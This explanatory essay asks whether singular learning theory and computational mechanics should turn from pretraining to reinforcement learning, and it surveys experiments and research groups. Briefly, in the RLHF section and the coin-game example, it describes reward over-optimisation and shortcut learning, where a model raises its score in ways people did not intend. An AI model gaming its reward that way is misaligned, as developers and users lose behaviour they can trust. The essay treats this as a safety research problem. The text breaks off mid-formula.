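# Should foundational learning theory shift its focus from pretraining to reinforcement learning?

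## How language models are trained, and the two theories in question

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies what a system will learn from its training and how it will then behave on cases it never saw. AI safety researchers have done sustained work on two such theories. Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over some twenty years. Computational mechanics grew out of the study of chaos and the limits of prediction in physics. Researchers have tried out both mainly on neural networks that learn to predict a fixed body of data. Frontier language models start that way too, but developers then train them further, increasingly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts and a score determines which of its actions become more likely. Deciding whether theorists should now turn to that later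 training requires some knowledge of both the training and the mathematics.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions to trillions of adjustable numbers.

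Pretraining comes first. The network goes through a very large fixed body of text (web pages, books, code), usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. An optimiser, gradient descent, adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network gives to each token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the average loss has two parts, the entropy of human writing, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities approximate the real ones. The target of pretraining is fixed, because the network's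 outputs don't change the text it has to predict.

The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush and immediately goes on to mention the governor of Florida. Tülu 3, a version of the same model with further training, gives the name in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

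Post-training covers all training after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to predict the replies, using the same loss as in pretraining but computing it only on the reply tokens. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. Because the model is still learning to predict fixed data, a theory of pretraining can in principle cover this stage without new mathematics.

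That stops being true with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many qualities that people want in an answer are easy to judge but hard to write down as a formula. Developers show people, or nowadays often another AI, two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. It is trained so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely one answer is to be preferred to the other. If one answer scores a point higher, its predicted chance of being preferred is 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the language model can raise its score in ways that no person would like. Lambert lists this over-optimisation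 as the main difficulty of RLHF.

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without the stand-in. A program checks the final answer against the known one, or runs tests on the code, and the result is the reward. The Tülu 3 team named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized it with its R1 model in 2025. In both RLHF and RLVR, the model usually receives one reward for a whole answer, and no outside world changes as it writes. Older RL, for games and robots, had both a changing world and rewards along the way. Language model training is now moving back towards that setup. Lambert marks 2026 as the year of agentic training, in which a model works over many turns, uses tools, and sees the results of its actions.

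### One reinforcement-learning step on a maths problem

Suppose a language model is asked to compute 17 × 24, which equals 408. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, the policy is the model, the situation is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. A trajectory is one complete run of observations and actions, which here is one full worked solution. The reward is 1 if the final number is 408 and 0 otherwise.

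The trainer has the model write, say, four solutions. They end in 408, 398, 418 and 384, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Next comes the update, and nearly all the algorithms in use share one form for it, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes as

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) for the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π for the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. A, the advantage, is a number for how much better than usual the result was. A positive A moves the parameters so as to make the action more likely, a negative A does the reverse. The formula holds without any knowledge of how the environment works. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and only the choices depend on θ, so the responses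 drop out of the gradient.

The algorithms differ in how they compute A. REINFORCE, the oldest of them, subtracts a baseline from the reward to make the updates less noisy. If the baseline is the group average of 0.25, the correct solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced and which is now common for reasoning models, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, whether or not it belongs to a useful step. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far a batch can move a probability.

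Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy has a single parameter, which sets the chance of a correct solution, and that this chance starts at 25%. One GRPO step on these four solutions, with a step size of 0.5, raises it to 29%. The policy's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable expected reward and the expected reward it gets, falls from 0.75 to 0.71. If all four solutions had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The step would have reinforced bad reasoning if the correct solution had reached its answer that way by luck.

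Then the trainer samples again, from the changed policy. The training data are therefore the model's own output, and they shift with every update.

Many recipes add a brake. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before RL, and the full objective becomes

J = E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E means the average over the policy's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-parameter example the policy that maximises J can be worked out exactly: it multiplies the reference odds of a correct solution by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the model would settle at 48% correct, well short of perfection, because further gains would cost more in penalty than they bring in reward. With β = 0.1 it would go above 99.9%. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models switch the penalty off altogether, and then nothing in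 the objective ties the final policy to the base model.

### Singular learning theory

SLT starts from the fact that different parameters can make a neural network compute the same function. For example, a common type of neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving all those that lead out doesn't change the network's behavior. Classical statistics assumes instead that each parameter setting gives its own probability distribution, and that the smallest change to the parameters changes the distribution. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who brought SLT into AI safety, explained to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that many standard theorems need both assumptions. Models that violate them are called singular.

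The doubling and halving can be done throughout the network, so it does little to distinguish one solution from another. Other ways of changing the weights without changing the network's output exist only for some settings of the weights. For example, if all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading in can take any value. A solution with more of these freedoms is more degenerate, which in SLT means it is simpler.

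The theory measures this by volume. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², there is one best point, and the settings with a loss below 0.01 fill 0.8% of the square. If the loss is a²b², an example that Levine uses, every point on either axis has zero loss, and the settings below 0.01 fill 33% of the square. When the threshold is lowered to 0.0001, the region below it shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case, which is ordinary, and by a factor of only 6 in the second, which is singular. The learning coefficient, λ, describes this shrinkage. The volume of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor, so λ is 1 for a² + b² and ½ for a²b². An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and a singular one has at most that and often much less. Murfet gave Filan a rule of thumb for the simplest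 cases, that λ is half the number of squared terms in the loss. With ten parameters, λ is 5 if all of them affect the loss and 4 if two do not.

Its importance comes from Watanabe's formula for the free energy, which in simplified form is

F = nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best parameters in some region of parameter space, λ is that region's learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the region's parameters assign to the data, where the average is weighted by a prior (a weighting of the parameters set before any data came in). In Bayesian learning, the data turn the prior into a posterior, and the region with the lowest F gets the largest share of it. The λ log n term arises because, after n examples, only parameters whose loss is within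 about 1/n of the best still contribute much to the average. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. The full theorem also includes a small term in log log n and a bounded random remainder.

The formula trades accuracy against simplicity, and it gives accuracy more weight as the amount of data grows. Compare a crude solution with L = 0.50 and λ = 5 to an intricate one with L = 0.49 and λ = 50. At 10,000 examples, the crude solution has a free energy of 5,046 and the intricate one 5,361, so the crude one dominates. At 100,000 examples, the figures are 50,058 and 49,576, so the intricate one dominates. The switch happens near 48,600 examples, and it is sharp because posterior weight depends exponentially on F. About 500 examples before that point, the crude solution still holds 99% of the weight between the two, and about 500 after it, the intricate one does.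 A rapid shift like this, from one kind of solution to a qualitatively different one, is called a phase transition.

Nobody can survey the whole parameter space of a real network, so researchers estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent measured around the one setting that training reached. They start from the trained parameters, run gradient descent with added noise while keeping the network nearby, and record how much the loss rises. At a highly degenerate setting, most small changes to the parameters don't raise the loss, so the recorded rise is small and the LLC is low. At the right noise level, the rise in total loss over n examples is λ log n, where λ is the LLC. With a million examples, a rise of 1,380 means an LLC of about 100. A low LLC also goes with good generalisation, because the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data from the same source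 is λ/n.

All of this is proved for Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Levine considers it a central open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions by the same geometry. A low λ also doesn't guarantee that a solution is the one the developers intended, because a shortcut that works on the training data may well be simpler than the intended solution.

### Computational mechanics

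Computational mechanics describes what any optimal predictor of the data has to remember, and makes no claim about which parameters training will find. A predictor could remember the entire past, but the number of possible pasts grows exponentially with their length. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, the physicist Paul Riechers told Filan how to avoid tracking them all: "don't distinguish pasts that don't distinguish themselves for the purpose of prediction". If two pasts lead to the same probabilities for everything that may follow, a predictor can treat them as one.

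The usual setting is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly among hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. For example, suppose an inspector can see the items a machine makes but not the machine itself, which is either sound or worn. A sound machine makes a faulty item 10% of the time, and a worn one does so 50% of the time. After each item, a sound machine becomes worn with probability 10%, and a worn one is repaired with probability 30%.

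The inspector's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Suppose it begins at 75% sound and 25% worn, the long-run average for this machine. The chance of a faulty item is then 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 20%. If the first item is faulty, Bayes' rule weights each state's probability by how likely that state is to produce a fault, and the probability that the machine was worn rises to 0.125 / 0.20 = 62.5%. The machine may change state before the next item, so the probability that it is worn by then is 0.625 × 0.70 + 0.375 × 0.10 = 47.5%. The chance that the next item is faulty is therefore 29%, up from 20%. If the first item had been good, that chance would have fallen to just under 18%.

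The inspector only needs to remember this number, 47.5%, because any two histories that lead to it give identical forecasts from then on. A belief state is a point on a line when there are two hidden states and a point in a triangle when there are three. In general, the set of belief states that a process can produce has its own geometry, which we can calculate before training any network on the process.

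A result from about 2001 by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield provides the link to language models. Riechers told Filan it implies that any predictor that predicts the next token as well as possible also predicts the entire future as well as possible. So a network that did its pretraining task perfectly would have to track the belief states of whatever process generated its text. Real networks don't predict perfectly, so it takes experiments to find out whether they contain anything like belief states.

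An agent that acts on the world can also use belief states. In Levine's more general version, the probability of moving from one hidden state to another depends on the agent's last action, and the agent updates its belief using both its actions and its observations. An inspector who could order repairs would do the same calculation with different transition probabilities. Bayes' rule gives only the inspector's belief about the hidden state, though, and the choice of repairs also depends on a reward, which is not part of pure prediction.

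### Who works on the theories, and what they want from them

The research group Timaeus began in October 2023, working mainly with SLT and also with developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct its research. In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and alignment researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, founded Resolution, a larger nonprofit where SLT is one of several lines of work. It was first called Sequent. Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the new name refers in part to the resolution of singularities. This technique from algebraic geometry is used to compute a learning coefficient by hand. Money is no longer the obstacle it was, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million outright and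 $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

Simplex does the corresponding work in computational mechanics. Riechers founded it with Adam Shai, a neuroscientist by training, and its stated aim is a principled science of the representations and behaviour of AI systems. In *AI Safety*, the Astera Institute, a nonprofit, calls Simplex its largest effort towards a scientific understanding of intelligence.

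Both groups want assurance that testing alone cannot provide. Two networks can do equally well in training through different internal mechanisms, then behave differently on inputs unlike any in their training. Levine retells the standard example of a video game in which an agent had to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to move right, which earned full reward until someone moved the coin. No number of further tests on the original levels would have exposed the mistake. UK AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, describes the same problem in systems with more at stake, where a model may do well on its training loss but act unsafely elsewhere, for example because the inputs shifted or the reward was wrong to begin with. Resolution's founders go further. They doubt that the experimental programmes at AI companies can give confidence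 in a superintelligent system before anyone trains it, and they look to theory for reasons to expect that good behaviour under observation will carry over to situations nobody can control.

The agent in the coin game learned by reinforcement. SLT and computational mechanics were both developed by studying prediction, where the data are fixed and the model's output doesn't affect them. Language model training is moving towards reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data and a reward determines what it keeps. Should the theories shift their focus too, and how much of what they have established would still hold if they did?

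## What the theories have achieved on pretraining, and what that rests on

Both theories became experimental when researchers applied them to networks that learn to predict. With SLT, researchers have divided training runs into stages, located a known circuit inside a network, and influenced which of two algorithms a network learns. With computational mechanics, they have calculated the shape of a network's internal representation before training it. These results are the main argument for keeping the theories focused on pretraining. The strength of that argument depends on how solid the results are and on which features of pretraining made them possible.

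### Measuring the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the LLC as a complexity measure for neural networks. The usual estimator relies on the noisy descent from the previous section, whose full name is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). As it wanders around the trained weights w*, it comes to visit a nearby setting w with probability proportional to

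exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L is the average loss on n examples, β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise, and γ sets the pull back to w*. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*)

With nβ = 30, for example, an average rise of 1.5 gives an LLC of 45. Estimating the LLC takes modest compute for small networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports using eight walks of 4,000 steps and discarding the first 2,500 steps of each, which took about one hour in total on a specialised chip for a whole training run.

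The accuracy is harder to judge, because mathematicians know the true value for very few networks. The usual test case is deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), some walks in these tests failed by "blowing up". *From Global to Local* (2025) extends the comparison to deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where samplers that adapt their step size did best.

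The theory behind the estimator sets β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples, but researchers often choose other values because the sampler behaves better, as *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) acknowledges. The value of 30 above is one of these. With a smaller nβ, the sampled weights move much further from w* than they would in the limit where λ has its exact meaning. LLC estimates are therefore more reliable for comparing networks measured in the same way than as absolute numbers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the pull towards w* as an "ad-hoc localizing term" and proposes a different measure of volume that needs far fewer samples.

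### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of two small networks during training. Both were transformers, the standard architecture for language models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. The team marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in what each network could do.

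The language model went through five stages. In the first 900 training steps, it learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three and four tokens. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit. In this circuit, one head records which token came before each position, and a second head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the circuit predicts "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. The team found nothing corresponding to the fifth stage.

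The regression model is more interesting for safety because it got worse in a way that its performance on typical inputs would not have revealed. It first predicted zero regardless of its examples, then learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and its LLC fell sharply.

Other random starting points gave similar stages. The evidence is still correlational, and Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish that changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour. A later version of the paper replaces "Drives" in the title with "and". The falls in the LLC are also puzzling, because in the standard picture from Watanabe's formula, more data push learning towards solutions with lower loss and higher λ. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but nobody has a full theoretical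 account of these stages.

### From reading a network to shaping it

The LLC is one number for a whole network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, broke it down by component and by type of data. Take a single attention head, freeze all the other weights, and let only that head's weights wander. The average rise in loss shows how tightly the data constrain the head. Now suppose that the training data contained slightly more computer code. The rate at which the average would change is the head's susceptibility to code. There is no need to retrain the network to find it, because for small changes

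χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where φ is the rise in loss due to the head, ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, and the covariance runs over the weights that the sampler visits. The new data can be as little as one token in one context.

Baker and colleagues computed these values for the 16 heads of the same 3-million-parameter language model, over many thousands of tokens, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. One pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads mostly respond together. The second pattern, associated with the induction circuit, accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, so little that a sceptic could take it for noise from those figures alone.

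The best reply came from an attempt to run the calculation backwards. If μ stands for the measured properties of the heads and h for the mixture of training data, susceptibilities give the change in μ that follows from a small change in h:

dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted change in the network. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this to decide what to train on. They took the tokens that the second pattern tied most closely to induction, gave them 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, and trained four models at each setting. At zero weight the induction circuit almost never formed. At four times the weight it formed sooner, and the models often had three induction heads where normal ones had one or two. The second pattern was therefore not noise. It is not very surprising that a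 network fails to learn induction when nothing rewards it for doing so, but the method picked the relevant tokens from measurements and not from a label that someone had attached to them.

In the second, harder experiment, a network had to decide whether a string of brackets was well formed, as (()()) is. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in an impossible order. A network could therefore fit all the data either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. As in the coin game, you can't tell from training performance which rule the network has learned. 100 networks trained on the original data averaged 31% on the missing strings, because most had learned to count.

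Since both rules fit the data perfectly, the nL terms in their free energies are equal, and training should favour the rule with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet measured which training strings raised the LLC of each solution. Otherwise well-formed strings with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution. When they added more of these strings and trained 100 new networks, every network learned to count, and average accuracy on the missing strings fell to 0.4%. They expected a second kind of string, with nearly equal counts, to favour nesting, and when they added more of those, accuracy rose to 50%. The added strings gave no evidence for either rule, because both rules reject all of them.

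Wang and Murfet designed the strings in the second intervention to raise the LLC of the counting solution. The strings instead lowered the LLC of both solutions, and the intervention worked because they lowered it more for nesting. The formula holds for infinitesimal changes in the data, but the experiment made sizeable ones.

Most of this work used very small networks, but the methods have since been applied to larger ones. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) maps 780,000 susceptibility vectors from Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters, and finds clusters for parts of natural language, mathematics and code. Wang and Murfet report that half of these clusters match features that an unrelated technique, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a model five times larger. By November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter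 Scale* (2026) had extended the work to models with a billion parameters. Small scale is therefore becoming a weaker objection to SLT.

### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

A more basic weakness is that the argument about brackets assumes gradient descent ends up where a Bayesian posterior would concentrate. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis, and Hoogland and colleagues use it only as an analogy.

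Theorists can derive the link between gradient descent and posterior sampling under restrictive conditions. Developers compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes the updates noisy, and noisy descent can behave like a sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out when ordinary stochastic gradient descent approximates sampling from a posterior: the steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise must vary slowly across parameter space.

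The last condition is doubtful for the networks that SLT is about. Consider a model that outputs the product ab and is trained to fit random noise around zero. Its excess loss is a²b², the singular example from the previous section. When a is zero, the gradient noise in a is proportional to b, so it vanishes at a = b = 0, which is the most degenerate point. Gradient descent may therefore favour that point partly because it gets stuck where the noise vanishes, an effect that a Bayesian posterior does not have.

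*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) proves a firmer result for SGLD, the sampler behind LLC estimates. At small learning rates, weights drift from less singular regions towards more singular ones, as SLT requires, and the pull grows without limit as the weights approach them. However, SGLD adds its noise artificially, and the proof doesn't cover networks with non-analytic neurons, such as the common ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise.

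Experiments offer some support. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, in which Bayesian inference and gradient descent both jumped between the same kinds of solution. In the bracket experiment, a Bayesian calculation also correctly predicted how gradient descent would respond to new data. Another option is to make a weaker claim. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of any point that training reaches as a "local Bayesian model" and uses that model to study the network. This makes the measurements meaningful but doesn't explain why training reached that point.

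### Belief states in small predictors

Computational mechanics doesn't have this problem, because it makes no claim about how training finds a solution. Its supporters instead had to show that real, imperfect networks contain belief states at all.

Their standard test is a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. Each state has a different most likely symbol, which it emits with probability α, and the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, an observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of one third. If the first symbol is the most likely one for state 1, the belief in state 1 rises to 60%. Seeing the same symbol again raises it to 73%, whereas seeing the most likely symbol for state 2 would lower it to 32%. The possible beliefs form a triangle, and each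 symbol maps this triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. The three symbols produce three copies, each of which contains three more after the next symbol, and repeating this makes the reachable beliefs form a fractal.

Shai, Riechers and three co-authors trained a transformer to predict such sequences in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to as the network processes a token. A linear map from those numbers to the belief states recovered the fractal in a two-dimensional slice of the residual stream. The network was trained only on the symbols, and the researchers had calculated the fractal from the process alone.

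Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a transformer approximates these beliefs. Exact updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the last, but an attention head processes all earlier symbols at once and adds up their contributions. At best, it can start from a probability of one third for each state and add a separate correction for each symbol. In Mess3 the effect of a symbol n steps back shrinks as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, so with x = 0.15 each step back multiplies it by 0.55. The sum is close to the exact answer at first. After two of the symbol that state 1 emits most often, it gives state 1 a probability of 75%, against an exact 73%. After a long run of that symbol it reaches 93%, while the exact belief levels off at 82%. The team found the predicted decay in the attention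 weights and a distorted fractal after the attention layer, which the next part of the network reshaped into nearly the correct one.

They also made a prediction that could easily have failed. When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign, and a single head shouldn't be able to produce them because attention weights can't be negative. A network with one head did perform worse on such data, and a network with two found the predicted solution, with one head for each sign. These results cover one family of processes and a one-layer network, and Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent finds these circuits.

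The world has far more hidden states than Mess3's three, but a transformer may be able to keep belief states for real text manageable by keeping a separate belief about each part of the world. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five small processes into one stream in which every token encoded an output from all five. A joint belief over every combination of hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 and lose no information when the processes are independent. The trained transformer had 120 dimensions available but used about 11 to hold 95% of the variation in its activity, and a version with 480 gave similar results. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the tokens, which makes separate beliefs inaccurate, the network still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred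 training steps and only later used more.

That early bias toward separate parts comes from how networks learn and doesn't follow from the theory of optimal prediction alone. It gives some reason to expect manageable structure in large models too, but the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial data and from older recurrent networks, where the result held only partly.

### Belief states in real language models

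Until 2026, the obvious reply was that nobody had found belief states in a model trained on human language. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for them in six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. Without training the models further, they gave each one a string of 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, leaving it to infer the pattern from context. They used 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the pretraining data.

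The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Late in the string, a linear map from the models' activity to the correct belief states had an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. The fit collapsed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs. For two of the four families of process, the original fit was better than next-letter probabilities could explain. When the researchers replaced the belief in the model's activity with a different one over the last ten letters, the predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Substituting a random belief had no such effect.

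Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, did similar experiments and reached a less favourable conclusion. They too could read belief states from the activity of a model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. But in some early layers where the belief was easy to read, changing it had no effect on the output, and in another model, OLMo-2-1B, interventions on it failed entirely. Of the representations they tested, a weighted summary of the last few symbols had the most influence on predictions. They conclude that language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference".

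These findings conflict less than they seem to. Balcells and colleagues also report that the largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters, even though its activity held more information. When a process forgets quickly, predictions from a short window are almost the same as predictions from a full belief state. In Mess3 with x = 0.15, a symbol loses over 99% of its influence in eight steps. The two accounts can be told apart only on processes with a long memory. Dai and colleagues included some of these, and the window did better than the other candidates. Real language models seem to carry belief states and use them in part. It is unknown whether they do the same for ordinary English, because no one can write down the hidden process behind it.

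### What reinforcement learning takes away

These results have four features of pretraining in common. RL removes or weakens all of them.

Pretraining draws its data from a fixed distribution. Watanabe's formula, the LLC estimate and the definition of susceptibility all assume independent examples from such a distribution, and the belief-state experiments use a process whose rules stay the same. In RL the examples are the model's own answers, so each update changes their distribution. Researchers could freeze a model halfway through RL and collect a large batch of its answers, but the LLC sampler has to compare that model with neighbouring models, which would produce different answers. The standard correction reweights each answer according to how likely the neighbour is to produce it. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, raising the probability of every token by 1% multiplies that weight by about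 21,000, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. The alternative is to generate new answers at every step of the sampler's walk.

The learner in pretraining also has no influence on its data, which makes sudden changes easier to interpret. When the LLC of a language model levels off or jumps, the text it learns from has not changed, so the explanation must lie in the network and its optimiser. In RL, the data can change too. With GRPO and four answers per problem, the model learns only when some answers succeed and others fail. A model with a 1% chance of success gets such a mixed group 4% of the time, and one with a 25% chance gets it 68% of the time. Its progress can therefore speed up suddenly because it has begun to produce useful data, without the switch between competing solutions that SLT describes. For computational mechanics, the influence of actions means that researchers must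 know the policy before they can draw the expected shape. An inspector who keeps ordering repairs will rarely come to believe that the machine is worn, so that part of the triangle stays nearly empty.

The log-loss objective ties both theories to probability. With log-loss, exp(−nL) is the probability that the model gives to the data, which makes F a Bayesian quantity. A reward is not the logarithm of any probability. Theorists can look for a substitute for log-loss, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) does with regret, but they then have to derive the formula again.

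Log-loss also has a known optimum, the true distribution of the data. Every perfect predictor must match that distribution, and so must retain whatever information about the past the distribution depends on. With reward, many policies can earn the maximum, and some need no beliefs. If repairs were free and harmless, the inspector's best policy would be to order one after every item without looking. The KL penalty partly fixes this by making the best policy unique. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β). The reasoning recipes that drop the penalty also lose this uniqueness.

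Finally, pretraining begins from random weights. The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found describe how structure first forms in a network, and in Watanabe's formula the influence of the starting assumptions becomes negligible as the data grow. RL begins with an already capable model and may stop long before the starting point ceases to matter. This weakens the explanations more than the measuring tools, because LLC estimates and susceptibilities already describe only the neighbourhood of one trained model. Belief states may already have formed during pretraining, so researchers have to compare the model before and after RL to learn what RL did to them.

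Supervised fine-tuning lacks only this last feature. The same is true of an RLHF reward model that starts from a pretrained network, because it learns to predict a fixed set of recorded preferences.

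## How much of training is now reinforcement learning

RL's share of the compute used to train frontier models rose very quickly in 2025. If RL now takes up most of that compute, a theory of pretraining covers only the smaller part of how these models are made, which is one argument for moving theory to RL. But few figures are public, and compute is a poor guide to how much of the finished model RL determines.

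### What developers have disclosed

The most solid figure, based on counted hours rather than an outsider's estimate, is for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made in January 2025 by applying RL directly to a base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that its RL took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million chip hours of pretraining. Chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when generating text one token at a time, as in RL, than when processing whole documents in parallel, as in pretraining, so RL's share of the arithmetic was probably below 3.75%.

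The only figure available for OpenAI is a ratio. According to Khatri and colleagues, its o3 model of April 2025 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1, its first reasoning model. This doesn't determine how large RL was relative to pretraining, because a tenfold increase would bring o3 to 10% if o1's RL took 1% of its pretraining compute, and to 50% if it took 5%. OpenAI published charts of o1's scores against RL compute, but left the numbers off the compute axis.

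Observers read the highest RL share off a chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, in which the bars for pretraining and RL compute looked about equal. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3. In October 2025, without a published share from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), guessed that RL compute at the three companies was not quite equal to pretraining compute but not far off.

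All of these figures describe models from 2025. Developers have since released several more generations, so the figures don't show how much of training is RL at the end of 2026.

Even an exact total for RL compute would not show how a developer divided it. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide RL compute into generating answers, updating the policy and scoring. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO, varying the division while keeping the total roughly fixed. When simple rules supplied the reward, the best-scoring runs of the 3-billion-parameter model often spent about 72% of their compute on updates. When a second network scored the reasoning step by step, the best runs spent only about 44% on updates, partly because the scoring network used some of the budget. The rest of RL compute goes into producing and marking training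 data, whereas pretraining uses data that people have already written.

### One bit per trajectory

RL also gets far less feedback for each token it processes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford AIGI, 2025) makes this argument and measures the feedback in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits can single out one of four equally likely options, and about 17 can single out one of the 100,000 tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary. The next token in a real text carries less information because the context makes it partly predictable. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

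A pass-or-fail reward also answers a yes-or-no question, but it comes only once per trajectory. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

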